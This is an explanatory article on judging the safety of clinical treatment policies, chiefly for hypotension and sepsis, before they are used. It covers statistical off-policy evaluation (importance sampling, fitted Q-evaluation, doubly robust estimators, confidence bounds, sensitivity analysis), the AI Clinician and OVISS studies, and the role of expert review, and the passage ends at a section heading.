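# Combining statistical evaluation and human judgement for robust and safe decisions

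## What are statistical and human-centred approaches to safe decisions, and why combine them?

Combining statistical evaluation with human judgement is a way to assess whether a new decision rule is safe before it is used. The rule may assign treatments to patients, bail terms to defendants or offers to customers. Statistical methods estimate its results from records of past decisions. In human-centred methods, people who know the field examine the rule or its recommendations. Both approaches have known faults, and since the late 2010s some researchers have tried to use each to compensate for the other's.

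The National Science Foundation funded a Harvard project on combining these approaches from 2020 to 2023. According to the foundation, trying a new decision is costly, but hospitals, online courses and factories keep logs of past decisions and their outcomes. These logs are incomplete because people never tried some of the possible decisions and because some facts that mattered were not recorded. For example, a health record may list every laboratory test but contain nothing about the patient's home or work.

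### A patient with low blood pressure

Suppose an intensive care patient's mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, has fallen to 58 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Doctors commonly aim for at least 65 mmHg, and a reading below that counts as acute hypotension, an emergency. Each hour the team can give a fluid bolus (a rapid infusion into a vein), start or increase a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels), do both, or wait.

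Fluid can leak from the blood vessels into the lungs, while vasopressors can starve organs of blood and raise the heart's need for oxygen, according to *A Physiologic Approach to Hemodynamic Monitoring and Optimizing Oxygen Delivery*. *Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026) describes a trial in adults with septic shock, a circulatory failure that follows infection. Patients under an aggressive treatment protocol received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid within six hours, against 2 litres under usual care, and 48.1% of them died, against 33%. The protocol also involved vasopressors and transfusions, so the trial does not show that fluid alone caused the extra deaths. The 2026 international sepsis guidelines still suggest giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, based on low-certainty evidence, according to UMEM's *Educational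 Pearls*, a University of Maryland teaching site for emergency doctors.

Because the guidance is so limited, doctors treat similar patients differently, which makes their records useful for comparing treatments. Partly for this reason, hypotension has become a standard test case. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes it, with hourly decisions and the same 65 mmHg threshold.

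### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL* (Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2020) applies reinforcement learning to 10,142 stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. It divides up to 72 hours of each stay into one-hour steps.

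The state is the description of the patient at one step. In their study it consisted of 89 numbers, including age, heart rate, blood pressure, lactate, and markers for whether staff had recently taken a given measurement, since the decision to measure is a clue. The action is what the team does in that hour. Combining four levels of fluid with five of vasopressor gave 20 possible actions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, used only four: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both.

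The reward is a number that scores each step. Futoma and colleagues gave 1 for a blood pressure above 65 mmHg and progressively less for lower ones, down to 0 at 28, the lowest reading in their data, with an allowance for patients still producing enough urine. The choice of reward matters. In their work on sepsis, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) scored only survival or death at the end of each record, and warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that a short-term target such as blood pressure may not track survival very well.

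A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. Its value is the average total reward that following it would bring:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at hour $t$, $T$ is the number of hours, and $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over patients whose treatment follows the policy $\pi$. With $\gamma = 1$ and the blood-pressure reward above, a patient who stayed over 65 mmHg for all 72 hours would contribute 72 to that average.

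The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the records, here the habits of the doctors and nurses. Nobody wrote it down, so researchers have to estimate it. For each patient state, Futoma and colleagues looked up the 100 most similar recorded states and counted the actions staff took; if staff had waited in 60 of them, the estimated probability of waiting is 0.6. The evaluation policy is the new rule whose value someone wants to know before using it. For the patient above, it might be "start a vasopressor if the pressure is under 60 and one bolus has failed to raise it".

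### Why not simply try the new policy?

A researcher can test a game-playing policy by letting it play. Lu, Shahn and colleagues point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* that following an untested policy on patients could be unsafe. For example, when Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm on their sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher even though the data held almost no evidence of how equally sick patients fared with it.

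In a second experiment, the researchers let the algorithm decide only when to intubate (put a patient on a breathing tube). It intubated noticeably more often than the doctors had, because it had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could choose. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the excess went away. Any intensive-care doctor would immediately object to the policy from the first experiment, but the problem with the second is harder to catch because each single intubation might look defensible.

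A policy may still be tested in a trial on patients at some point. Before that, someone has to decide whether it deserves a trial, and must base that decision on the records, human judgement, or both.

### Two ways to judge a policy in advance

The statistical approach is off-policy evaluation (OPE), which estimates the value of the evaluation policy from records made under the behaviour policy. It draws on thousands of patients, and its estimates often come with a margin of error. Its main weakness is that it depends on conditions the records may not meet. One is support, or overlap, which means that every action the evaluation policy may take must also occur in the records in similar situations. The other is the absence of unobserved confounding, the bias that arises when something missing from the records affected both the action and the outcome. For example, if doctors gave vasopressors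 to patients who looked grey, and nobody recorded the greyness, the drug will look worse than it is.

The 2025 OVISS study used data from more than 14,000 patients to train and evaluate a policy for when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in septic shock. It projected that the policy would lower mortality, with an odds ratio of 0.81. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the data left out several likely causes of both treatment and outcome, such as the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. By OVISS's own sensitivity measure, a single missing factor with a 46% association with both vasopressin use and death could account for the entire gain. Murray and colleagues consider off-policy evaluation suitable for generating hypotheses, but not a replacement for testing a policy prospectively.

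The purely human approach is to make the policy understandable and ask experts to judge it. *Towards Better Healthcare with AIs Made for Human Validation*, a set of lecture slides by the Harvard computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez, divides methods for explaining a policy into local ones, which explain a single recommendation, and global ones, which convey the whole policy through examples or rules. An expert can notice an absurd recommendation without an estimate of its value. But experts are fallible, and a policy that seems sensible to them may still be worse than current practice. In an experiment included in the slides, explanations made people more accurate when the system's recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

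The two approaches are worth combining because they have different weaknesses. Calculations on the records cannot establish that they contain every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues say this takes knowledge of the disease and the ward. But a doctor cannot keep 10,000 stays in mind and judge whether one policy saves two more lives per hundred than another.

It is less certain how independent the faults are. The records come from doctors, and the experts are doctors too, so a harmful habit common to the whole profession could pass both checks. Futoma and colleagues explicitly assume that clinicians very rarely act unsafely. This is a reasonable starting point, but McMullan and Silversides cite a survey of intensive-care practice in which half the patients who had responded badly to a first fluid bolus were then given more fluid.

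### The 2019 proposal

Doshi-Velez argued for combining statistical and human-centred approaches in *Combining Statistical methods with Human Input for Evaluation and Optimization*, presented on 13 December 2019 at *Safety and Robustness in Decision Making*, a workshop at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The workshop concerned systems that must behave safely despite noise, changing conditions and wrong models, in fields from driving and power grids to finance and health care. Several other speakers presented better mathematical methods. One, from Cornell, derived the smallest error that any off-policy estimator can achieve, but found that some problems with very long sequences of decisions are still intractable.

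Doshi-Velez started from a similar limit. How much statistics can establish depends on which assumptions we can make and how varied the past decisions are. Beyond that limit, Doshi-Velez proposed involving people in two ways.

The first was to have the method find a varied set of policies, rather than a single best one, when several quite different policies have statistically indistinguishable outcomes, and let people choose among them. *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* (Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2019) had already introduced an algorithm for this. Its example is a drug that works about equally well as several small doses or one large one. A clinician may know whether a particular patient will remember to take all the small doses.

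The second was to let people validate or remove specific sources of sensitivity in an estimate. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) does this by measuring each record's influence, meaning how much the estimate changes when that record is removed. A doctor then examined the most influential records in a hypotension dataset. According to the talk's abstract, experts may make the estimate more robust, or they may only help researchers understand why it is fragile.

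The abstract sets out a research programme and reports no results. The National Science Foundation project that began the following year took up the second idea. In that project, statistical methods find the data that most influence an estimate, and people judge whether an estimate that relies on those data is reliable. The project also added an earlier step in which people check that the summary of a patient's history, on which everything else depends, makes sense to a human reader.

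### Where a person can enter

A person can contribute at five main points between the first records and the bedside.

| Point of entry | In the hypotension case | When |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the policy | A doctor reads the rule and looks for recommendations that make no clinical sense | Before use |
| Checking records | A doctor examines the few patient-hours that move the estimate most | Before use |
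| Predicting untried outcomes | A doctor judges what the pressure would have done if the team had given a vasopressor instead of fluid | Before use |
| Choosing among options | Doctors pick from several policies with nearly equal estimates | Before use, or at the bedside |
| Reviewing single cases | A doctor sees the recommendation for this patient in this hour and accepts or changes it | During use |

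A prediction of the third kind is a counterfactual annotation, which is an expert's or a model's estimate of what would have followed an action that nobody took. The table leaves out problem setup, which always involves people because someone has to decide what goes into the state and what earns a reward. Gottesman and colleagues urged in 2018 that clinicians evaluate each of these stages as well as the finished policy. Zhang and colleagues went through several rounds of this evaluation, adding patient features when clinicians asked for them.

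### Judging a policy and reviewing a case

The first three rows of the table are about judging a policy. Experts do this once, or once per version, away from any patient and with time to debate, and their verdict applies to everyone the policy later affects. The last row is human review, in which a person checks a system's recommendation and may change it before it takes effect. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. The reviewer works under time pressure but often has private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, such as how pale a patient looks or a remark from the family.

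Evidence about one of these activities may not hold for the other. Suppose off-policy evaluation gives a good value for the vasopressor rule, and the hospital then adopts it but lets doctors override it. If they override three recommendations in ten, patients receive a mixture of the evaluation policy and the doctors' own choices, and nobody has estimated the value of that mixture. It is hard to estimate from the old records because the doctors in them saw no recommendations, and seeing one may change what a doctor does even when they don't override it.

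Inspecting a policy and overriding it also take different skills. A specialist may spot a faulty pressure reading in a printed chart but still misjudge when to overrule a machine at three in the morning. Likewise, doctors who override badly may still inspect the policy well, so bad overrides are no reason to keep them off the panel that inspects it. A flaw that the panel misses can also harm more patients than a bad override, because the flaw recurs with every patient who reaches the same state, while the override affects only one.

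Choosing among options can mean judging a policy or deciding a single case. A department judges a policy when it picks one of four near-equal policies as its protocol. But a doctor who sees all four recommendations for the patient at 58 mmHg, and picks the one with less fluid because the lungs already sound wet, is deciding a single case. The value of that choice depends on what the doctor can hear that isn't in the record.

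## How can records show what an untried policy would achieve, and when do they fail to?

Old records are informative about a new policy because clinicians sometimes did what the new policy would have done. Off-policy evaluation methods give those occasions extra weight in an average, use the records to train a model that predicts outcomes under the new policy, or do both.

### Importance sampling

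Suppose the records contain 100 patients in the same state, with a blood pressure of about 58 mmHg. Staff gave 80 of them fluid, and the pressure recovered in 40. They gave the other 20 a vasopressor, and it recovered in 14. The evaluation policy would choose each treatment half the time. Vasopressor patients make up a fifth of the records but would make up half of the patients under the evaluation policy, so each should count 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. Each fluid patient should count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The estimated recovery rate under the evaluation policy is (40 × 0.625 + 14 × 2.5)/100, or 60%, compared with 54% under the staff's policy.

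This is importance sampling. For a single decision, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, write it as

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

where $\pi_e$ is the evaluation policy, $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy, and $s_i$, $a_i$ and $r_i$ are the state, action and reward in record $i$. Over a sequence of decisions the ratios multiply. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, part of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, gives each patient a single weight

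$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i$$

where $G_i$ is the total discounted reward of patient $i$.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible sets of records equals the policy's true value. This requires full support, no unobserved confounding and correct behaviour probabilities. Researchers can only estimate those probabilities, and small errors multiply across steps. If the estimated probability is 10% too low at each of ten steps, the final weight is almost three times its correct value. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) examined this problem in sepsis records.

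The larger trouble with importance sampling is variance, since a few patients with huge weights can decide the result. One partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, because what staff do in hour nine cannot affect the blood pressure in hour three. Another is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

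$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The result is now an ordinary weighted average, so it cannot fall outside the range of returns in the records, but it is somewhat biased. With a single record the weight cancels out, and as Brunskill points out, the expected result is the value of the behaviour policy, whichever policy is being evaluated. The bias shrinks as records accumulate, and most clinical studies accept it in exchange for a bounded result.

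### The horizon problem and effective sample size

Many evaluation policies are deterministic, meaning that they prescribe exactly one action in each state. The weight given to a patient's record then drops to zero the first time the staff take a different action.

Suppose clinicians match such a policy half the time, independently at each of ten steps. The chance that a record matches throughout is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so only about ten of 10,000 patients count towards the estimate. If 80% of patients would survive under the policy, an estimate from ten patients has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is far too large to detect the improvements that matter in intensive care. With 72 hourly decisions, as in the longest hypotension stays, one would need more than $10^{21}$ patients to expect a single match.

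The effective sample size (ESS) expresses this loss as a number of patients:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If ten patients have a weight of 1,024 and the rest have zero, the formula gives an ESS of ten. In the single-decision example above, it gives 64 out of 100. An ESS far below the number of patients is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high ESS is only weak evidence that the estimate is right. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the evaluation policy is the estimated behaviour policy itself. Every ratio is then 1 and the ESS is 500, the full number of patients, even if the researchers estimated that policy badly.

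One way to keep the ESS high is to limit when the new policy gives advice. Zhang and colleagues let their hypotension policy give advice only where staff had used several treatments for similar patients. Its ESS was about 705 out of 1,000, whereas other attempts with the same data had reached a few hundred patients at most. The policy also scored better than current practice, at an estimated −0.30 against −0.67. But this method only works for policies that stay close to what doctors already do. A policy that differs more from current practice, and might be much better or much worse, remains hard to evaluate.

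### The direct method and fitted Q-evaluation

The direct method avoids weights. It fits a model $\hat R(s,a)$ that predicts the reward of each action in each state, and averages its predictions over the actions the evaluation policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \sum_s d_0(s) \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s)\, \hat R(s,a)$$

Here $d_0(s)$ is the share of patients in state $s$. Every record helps to fit the model, so the variance is usually low. The estimate can still be biased if the model has the wrong form or extrapolates to treatments that staff rarely gave.

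For sequences, the usual version is fitted Q-evaluation. $Q(s,a)$ stands for the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the evaluation policy from then on. The procedure starts with $Q_0 = 0$ everywhere. In each round it computes a target for every recorded step,

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state in the record, and then fits a regression that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$. The fitted regression becomes $Q_{k+1}$. The first round captures one hour of reward, the next captures two, and so on. At the end, one averages $Q$ over the patients' starting states and the policy's first actions.

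The regression joins an hour of one patient's stay to an hour of another's, so the method doesn't depend on finding the 1 patient in 1,024 who matches the policy from start to finish. It does depend on the Markov assumption, that the recorded state contains everything about the past that affects the future. If the state leaves out the three litres of fluid a patient received yesterday, the procedure will join that patient's hours to those of someone who received none. Errors in one round of regression also carry over into the targets for the next.

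Researchers can also build a simulated patient from the records and run the new policy on it. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, reports results from both a simulation and weighted importance sampling. It uses both because the weights become unstable when the policy differs much from practice, and the simulation is only as accurate as its model of the patient. The study used the same model to plan its treatments, and it acknowledges the concern that a policy could score well by exploiting the model's mistakes.

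### The doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For one decision,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat R(s_i,\pi_e) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \rho_i\left(r_i - \hat R(s_i,a_i)\right)$$

where $\hat R(s_i,\pi_e)$ is the model's prediction averaged over the evaluation policy's actions, and $\rho_i$ is the weight that importance sampling gives record $i$, $\pi_e(a_i \mid s_i)/\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)$.

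For the same 100 patients, the model might correctly predict a 50% recovery rate with fluid but wrongly predict 90% with a vasopressor. The direct method then gives 70%. The model predicted 18 recoveries among the 20 vasopressor patients and there were 14, so the correction is 2.5 × (−4)/100, or −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 60%. If instead the model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero and the estimate is again 60%. The estimate is therefore reliable if either the model or the weights are right, but it can be wrong if neither is.

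The doubly robust estimator also tends to have lower variance than importance sampling. As Mandyam and colleagues show, its weights multiply only the part of the reward that the model failed to predict, which is small when the model is good. The weights can still grow very large in long sequences. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* scores each hospital stay between −1 and 1, and warns that doubly robust estimates from a finite sample can fall outside that range.

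### What a high-confidence lower bound guarantees

A hospital may care less about the best guess than about how bad the policy could plausibly be. Brunskill's criterion for a safe method is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it will not replace the current policy with a worse one. The user chooses $\delta$, often 0.05. If each weighted return $X_i = w_iG_i$ is independent and lies between 0 and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

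$$V(\pi_e) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \;-\; b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with that probability. The hospital adopts the policy only if the right-hand side exceeds the value of current practice.

This bound is usually too loose to be useful for long sequences. In the ten-step example with returns between 0 and 1, the largest possible weighted return is 1,024. With 10,000 patients and $\delta = 0.05$, we would have to subtract about 12.5 from the estimate, even though the policy's average return cannot exceed 1. Reducing that amount to 0.05 would take about 630 million patients. Brunskill describes the same failure in a toy driving problem, where even 100,000 recorded runs gave a bound far below zero.

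Capping the largest weighted returns gives a tighter lower bound. When returns cannot be negative, capping can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid while $b$ shrinks. Brunskill's version uses 20% of the data to choose the cap and the other 80% to compute the bound. Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the patients, give even tighter bounds, but they are approximate and become unreliable when ten patients carry all the weight.

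The guarantee covers only error due to chance in which patients are in the records. It assumes that the behaviour probabilities are correct and that there is no confounding. It also applies only to a policy chosen in advance. If researchers compute 95% bounds for 500 policies, about 25 of the bounds may be too high, and researchers who choose the policy with the highest bound are more likely to choose one of those 25.

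### Failures that more computation cannot mend

*Missing support.* If a hospital has never prescribed a new drug, no estimator can reliably evaluate a policy that recommends it, as Mandyam and colleagues note. The software will usually produce an estimate anyway. If the policy would give the drug to 30% of patients, ordinary importance sampling in effect counts their reward as zero, weighted importance sampling leaves them out and scores the policy on the others, and the direct method extrapolates from other drugs. Bail records have a similar gap, known as selective labels, because nobody observes whether a detained defendant would have offended if released. One way to try to fill such gaps is with expert predictions, called counterfactual annotations.

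*Unobserved confounding.* *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* advises readers of a study to check whether the data include all the information that clinicians used. The earlier example of grey-looking patients shows why. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 of them look grey. Staff give a vasopressor to 80 of the grey patients, of whom 40 recover, and fluid to the other 20, of whom 8 recover. Among the 100 who don't look grey, 20 get a vasopressor, of whom 18 recover, and 80 get fluid, of whom 64 recover. In both groups, the recovery rate is ten percentage points higher with a vasopressor. But in records that omit greyness, 58% of patients recover with a vasopressor and 72% with fluid. With two million patients in the same proportions, the ranking would still be wrong, and the confidence interval would be much narrower.

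Outcomes can also go missing for reasons related to the outcome itself, for instance when patients leave the records because they are getting worse. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) includes a model of who drops out in its estimate. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) deals with missing rewards. Its test used 13,943 sepsis patients with complete rewards and deleted about 20% to 80% of the rewards, choosing which to delete in a way that depended on their values. The new estimator had the lowest error of the methods compared. But the deletions were artificial, and error was measured against a fitted Q-evaluation of the complete records, so the test shows that the estimator can compensate for missing data without showing how accurately it predicts patients' outcomes.

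An estimator measures only the reward it is given, so it misses anything important that the reward omits. If the reward is blood pressure, kidney damage doesn't count. Changing the reward means that new results can't be compared with old ones, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes of its own policies, each trained on a different reward. The paper therefore also measures how far each policy's doses are from the clinicians' and relates that gap to the patients' outcomes. But this reintroduces confounding, because patients who get unusual doses are often unusually ill.

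An outcome such as later quality of life doesn't exist for someone who has died. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) treats the value of such cases as something the data cannot determine, and examines worst-case regret, the most a policy could lose against a benchmark. The study applied this approach to ventilation in 1,429 severely ill sepsis patients. In one comparison, the resulting policy differed from the benchmark for only a few of them.

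An average can also hide harm to a minority. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) estimated, from a pilot of an AI health coach, that always using tools such as web search had the best overall value. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in themselves, the same policy did worse than never using tools, on both measures of reward. The pilot had seven users, so this finding only illustrates the risk, but computing values by subgroup takes very little extra work.

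### Turning assumed confounding into a range of values

Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on the strength of unobserved confounding and works out every value consistent with that limit. One common version, the marginal sensitivity model, supposes that the true odds of a patient getting the treatment differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor $\Gamma$ (gamma). $\Gamma = 1$ means no unobserved confounding. If the estimated probability of treatment is $p$, a treated patient's true weight lies between

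$$1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \Gamma\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

In the first example, 20 of 100 patients got a vasopressor, so $p = 0.2$, and 14 of those 20 recovered. Always giving a vasopressor therefore has an estimated value of 70%. With $\Gamma = 2$, each patient's weight can be anywhere from 3 to 9. In the worst case, the 14 who recovered have a weight of 3 and the other 6 have a weight of 9, so the value is 42/96, or 44%. The best case swaps the weights and gives 88%.

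The same calculation for always giving fluid yields 43% to 57%. The ranges overlap, so confounding of this strength could reverse the ranking. With $\Gamma = 1.5$, the vasopressor's value is at least 55% and fluid's is at most 54%, so the ranking narrowly holds, ignoring sampling error. A doctor must then judge whether an unrecorded sign such as greyness could change the odds of choosing a vasopressor by a factor of 1.5. Confounding matters much more over a sequence of decisions, because the errors multiply. An error of up to a factor of 1.5 at each of ten steps can distort the weight given to a patient's record by a factor of up to 58, and the range may then cover every possible value.

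The E-value reverses the calculation by giving the strength of confounding needed to explain away a result entirely. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is $RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$. Death was common in the OVISS vasopressin data, so the usual approximation to the risk ratio is the square root of the odds ratio. The odds ratio of 0.81 therefore becomes a risk ratio of 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.46, the source of the 46% that Murray and colleagues discuss. The same calculation for the confidence limit nearest to no effect, an odds ratio of 0.91, gives only about 1.27. A confounder associated with both treatment and death by risk ratios of 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically inconclusive.

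### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over such estimates concerns the "AI Clinician", a policy for treating sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018). They built it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units, from a research database run by Philips.

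The researchers described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours, and used a clustering algorithm to sort these descriptions into 750 states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards. They counted how often each action led from one state to another in the records, ignoring transitions seen fewer than five times, and computed the policy with the highest expected reward.

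They repeated this 500 times on different random samples of the Boston data, scored each policy by weighted importance sampling on the patients left out, and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound. A deterministic policy would have given most patients a weight of zero, so they evaluated each policy as if it took its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. In the Philips data, the chosen policy's median estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had been close to the recommended ones.

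Testing the chosen policy on a separate database was a strength, because it removed the advantage the policy gained from being picked as the best of 500. But the result depended a good deal on the estimate of the clinicians' behaviour policy. When the researchers held the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the clinicians' policy in 500 ways, the AI's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

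Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in one of the original AI Clinician charts, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 runs. They attributed this to importance sampling, which gives almost no weight to patients whose treatment differed from the policy's recommendation. A policy that recommends something unusual for the hardest cases is therefore barely scored on them, while the clinicians' score includes the patients who died despite good care.

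Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one step, so the record appears to show a vasopressor given to someone with normal pressure. A reward based only on survival also gives the algorithm no direct signal that vasopressors raise blood pressure. When they rebuilt the system on 5,366 patients, using one-hour steps, their version had a high estimated value but recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure.

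Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the reconstruction was a different model, trained only on patients who had received both drugs, and that one patient's chart proves nothing. Both objections are fair. They defended the survival reward by citing trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure or urine output did not improve survival, or worsened it. They conceded that four-hour intervals were coarse, and stressed that the system was a proof of concept, far from ready for clinical use.

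Their answer about the no-drug policy is less reassuring. They explained that the policy scored well because the method discards every patient who received a drug and so evaluates only the healthiest. The AI policy recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave, so it could not have benefited from this form of bias. But their explanation also means that the estimator can compare policies on different kinds of patients, and the patients weighted most heavily in evaluating the AI policy could be unrepresentative in some other way.

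The records also provided little support for evaluating the policy. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time, so the recommendations usually had some precedent. But a stay lasted about 14 steps on average, and even if clinicians had matched the policy half the time at every step, only about 1 stay in 16,000 of that length would have matched it throughout. The 1% allowance for other actions means the remaining patients still count, but with very little weight.

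When run with the clinicians' policy, the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, and the true figure was 22.5%. This confirms that the model reproduces what happened under that policy, but it is weak evidence about what would happen under a new one.

### Since the AI Clinician

Later work suggests that importance sampling was only part of the problem. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained a similar policy on 21,189 stays and estimated values from the fitted model, without importance weights. Giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid still scored about as well as the clinicians' treatment. Discarding treated patients cannot explain that result, which Liu and colleagues attribute to states that mix sicker and healthier patients. The healthier ones get less treatment and do better, so treatment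 looks harmful. Their method classified 69.9% of the clinicians' recorded actions as suboptimal with 99% confidence, but such confidence means little when the states are too crude.

Grouping patients on combinations of measurements that correlate with treatment and outcome reduced the mixing. This can help when the clustering has obscured recorded differences between patients, but not when those differences were never recorded.

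In *How Consistent Are Clinicians*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) asked whether the records contain enough variation in treatment to learn from. They trained 81 models on more than two million hourly steps from 33,779 patients to predict changes in three severity scores 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Some models received the doses of fluid and vasopressor that patients went on to get, and others received an uninformative average. The two sets of models predicted almost equally well. Shuffling the doses among patients also made little difference.

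Park and colleagues predicted doses poorly from the patient's state, especially for fluid, so this finding can't be explained by doctors treating similar patients identically. Doctors do vary, but apparently within a range where the differences have little measurable effect. That is a problem for off-policy evaluation, which needs variation in treatment that affects outcomes. It also makes a very large estimated benefit from rearranging the same doses look suspicious. The researchers call their results preliminary and allow that a better model might have found an effect, or that filling in missing measurements might have made patients look more alike than they were. They considered it an open question whether public hospital data can yield policies that improve on current practice.

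*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) based a tool for doctors on the AI Clinician, and Park and colleagues report that clinicians in such studies often found the recommendations spurious.

### When to start vasopressin

The OVISS study (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*) avoided several of these difficulties by considering only patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor, and only one decision each hour: whether to start vasopressin as well. The team derived a rule for this decision from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 628 others there and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere. With two possible actions instead of 25, and hourly steps, a given number of patients provides much more evidence about each action than it did for the AI Clinician.

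In the external data, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with the 31% in whom clinicians started it, and would have done so at a lower dose of norepinephrine. Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's advantage at 31 reward points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. The odds ratio of 0.81 came from a separate analysis, which compared deaths between patients whose care had agreed with the rule and those whose care had not.

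To check for confounding, the researchers calculated E-values, added hospital characteristics to the analysis, and ran falsification tests. One test replaced death as the outcome with whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block, which vasopressin could not plausibly affect. An apparent effect would have exposed a flaw in the method. Such tests can catch some mistakes, but passing them would not rule out confounding by a factor like the choice of antibiotic.

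The reward is also open to question. Murray and colleagues point out that a death lost 20 points while each reduction in norepinephrine earned 1, so twenty reductions could offset a death. Trials have found that drugs of this type reduce the need for norepinephrine and similar drugs, but their effect on mortality is much less certain (pooled risk ratio 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04). Some of the 31-point advantage may therefore reflect lower norepinephrine doses rather than lives saved. The mortality analysis doesn't have this problem, but it depends more directly on there being no serious confounding.

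In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to try the model in real clinical settings before expanding it nationally.

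## Can experts judge a policy by inspecting it?

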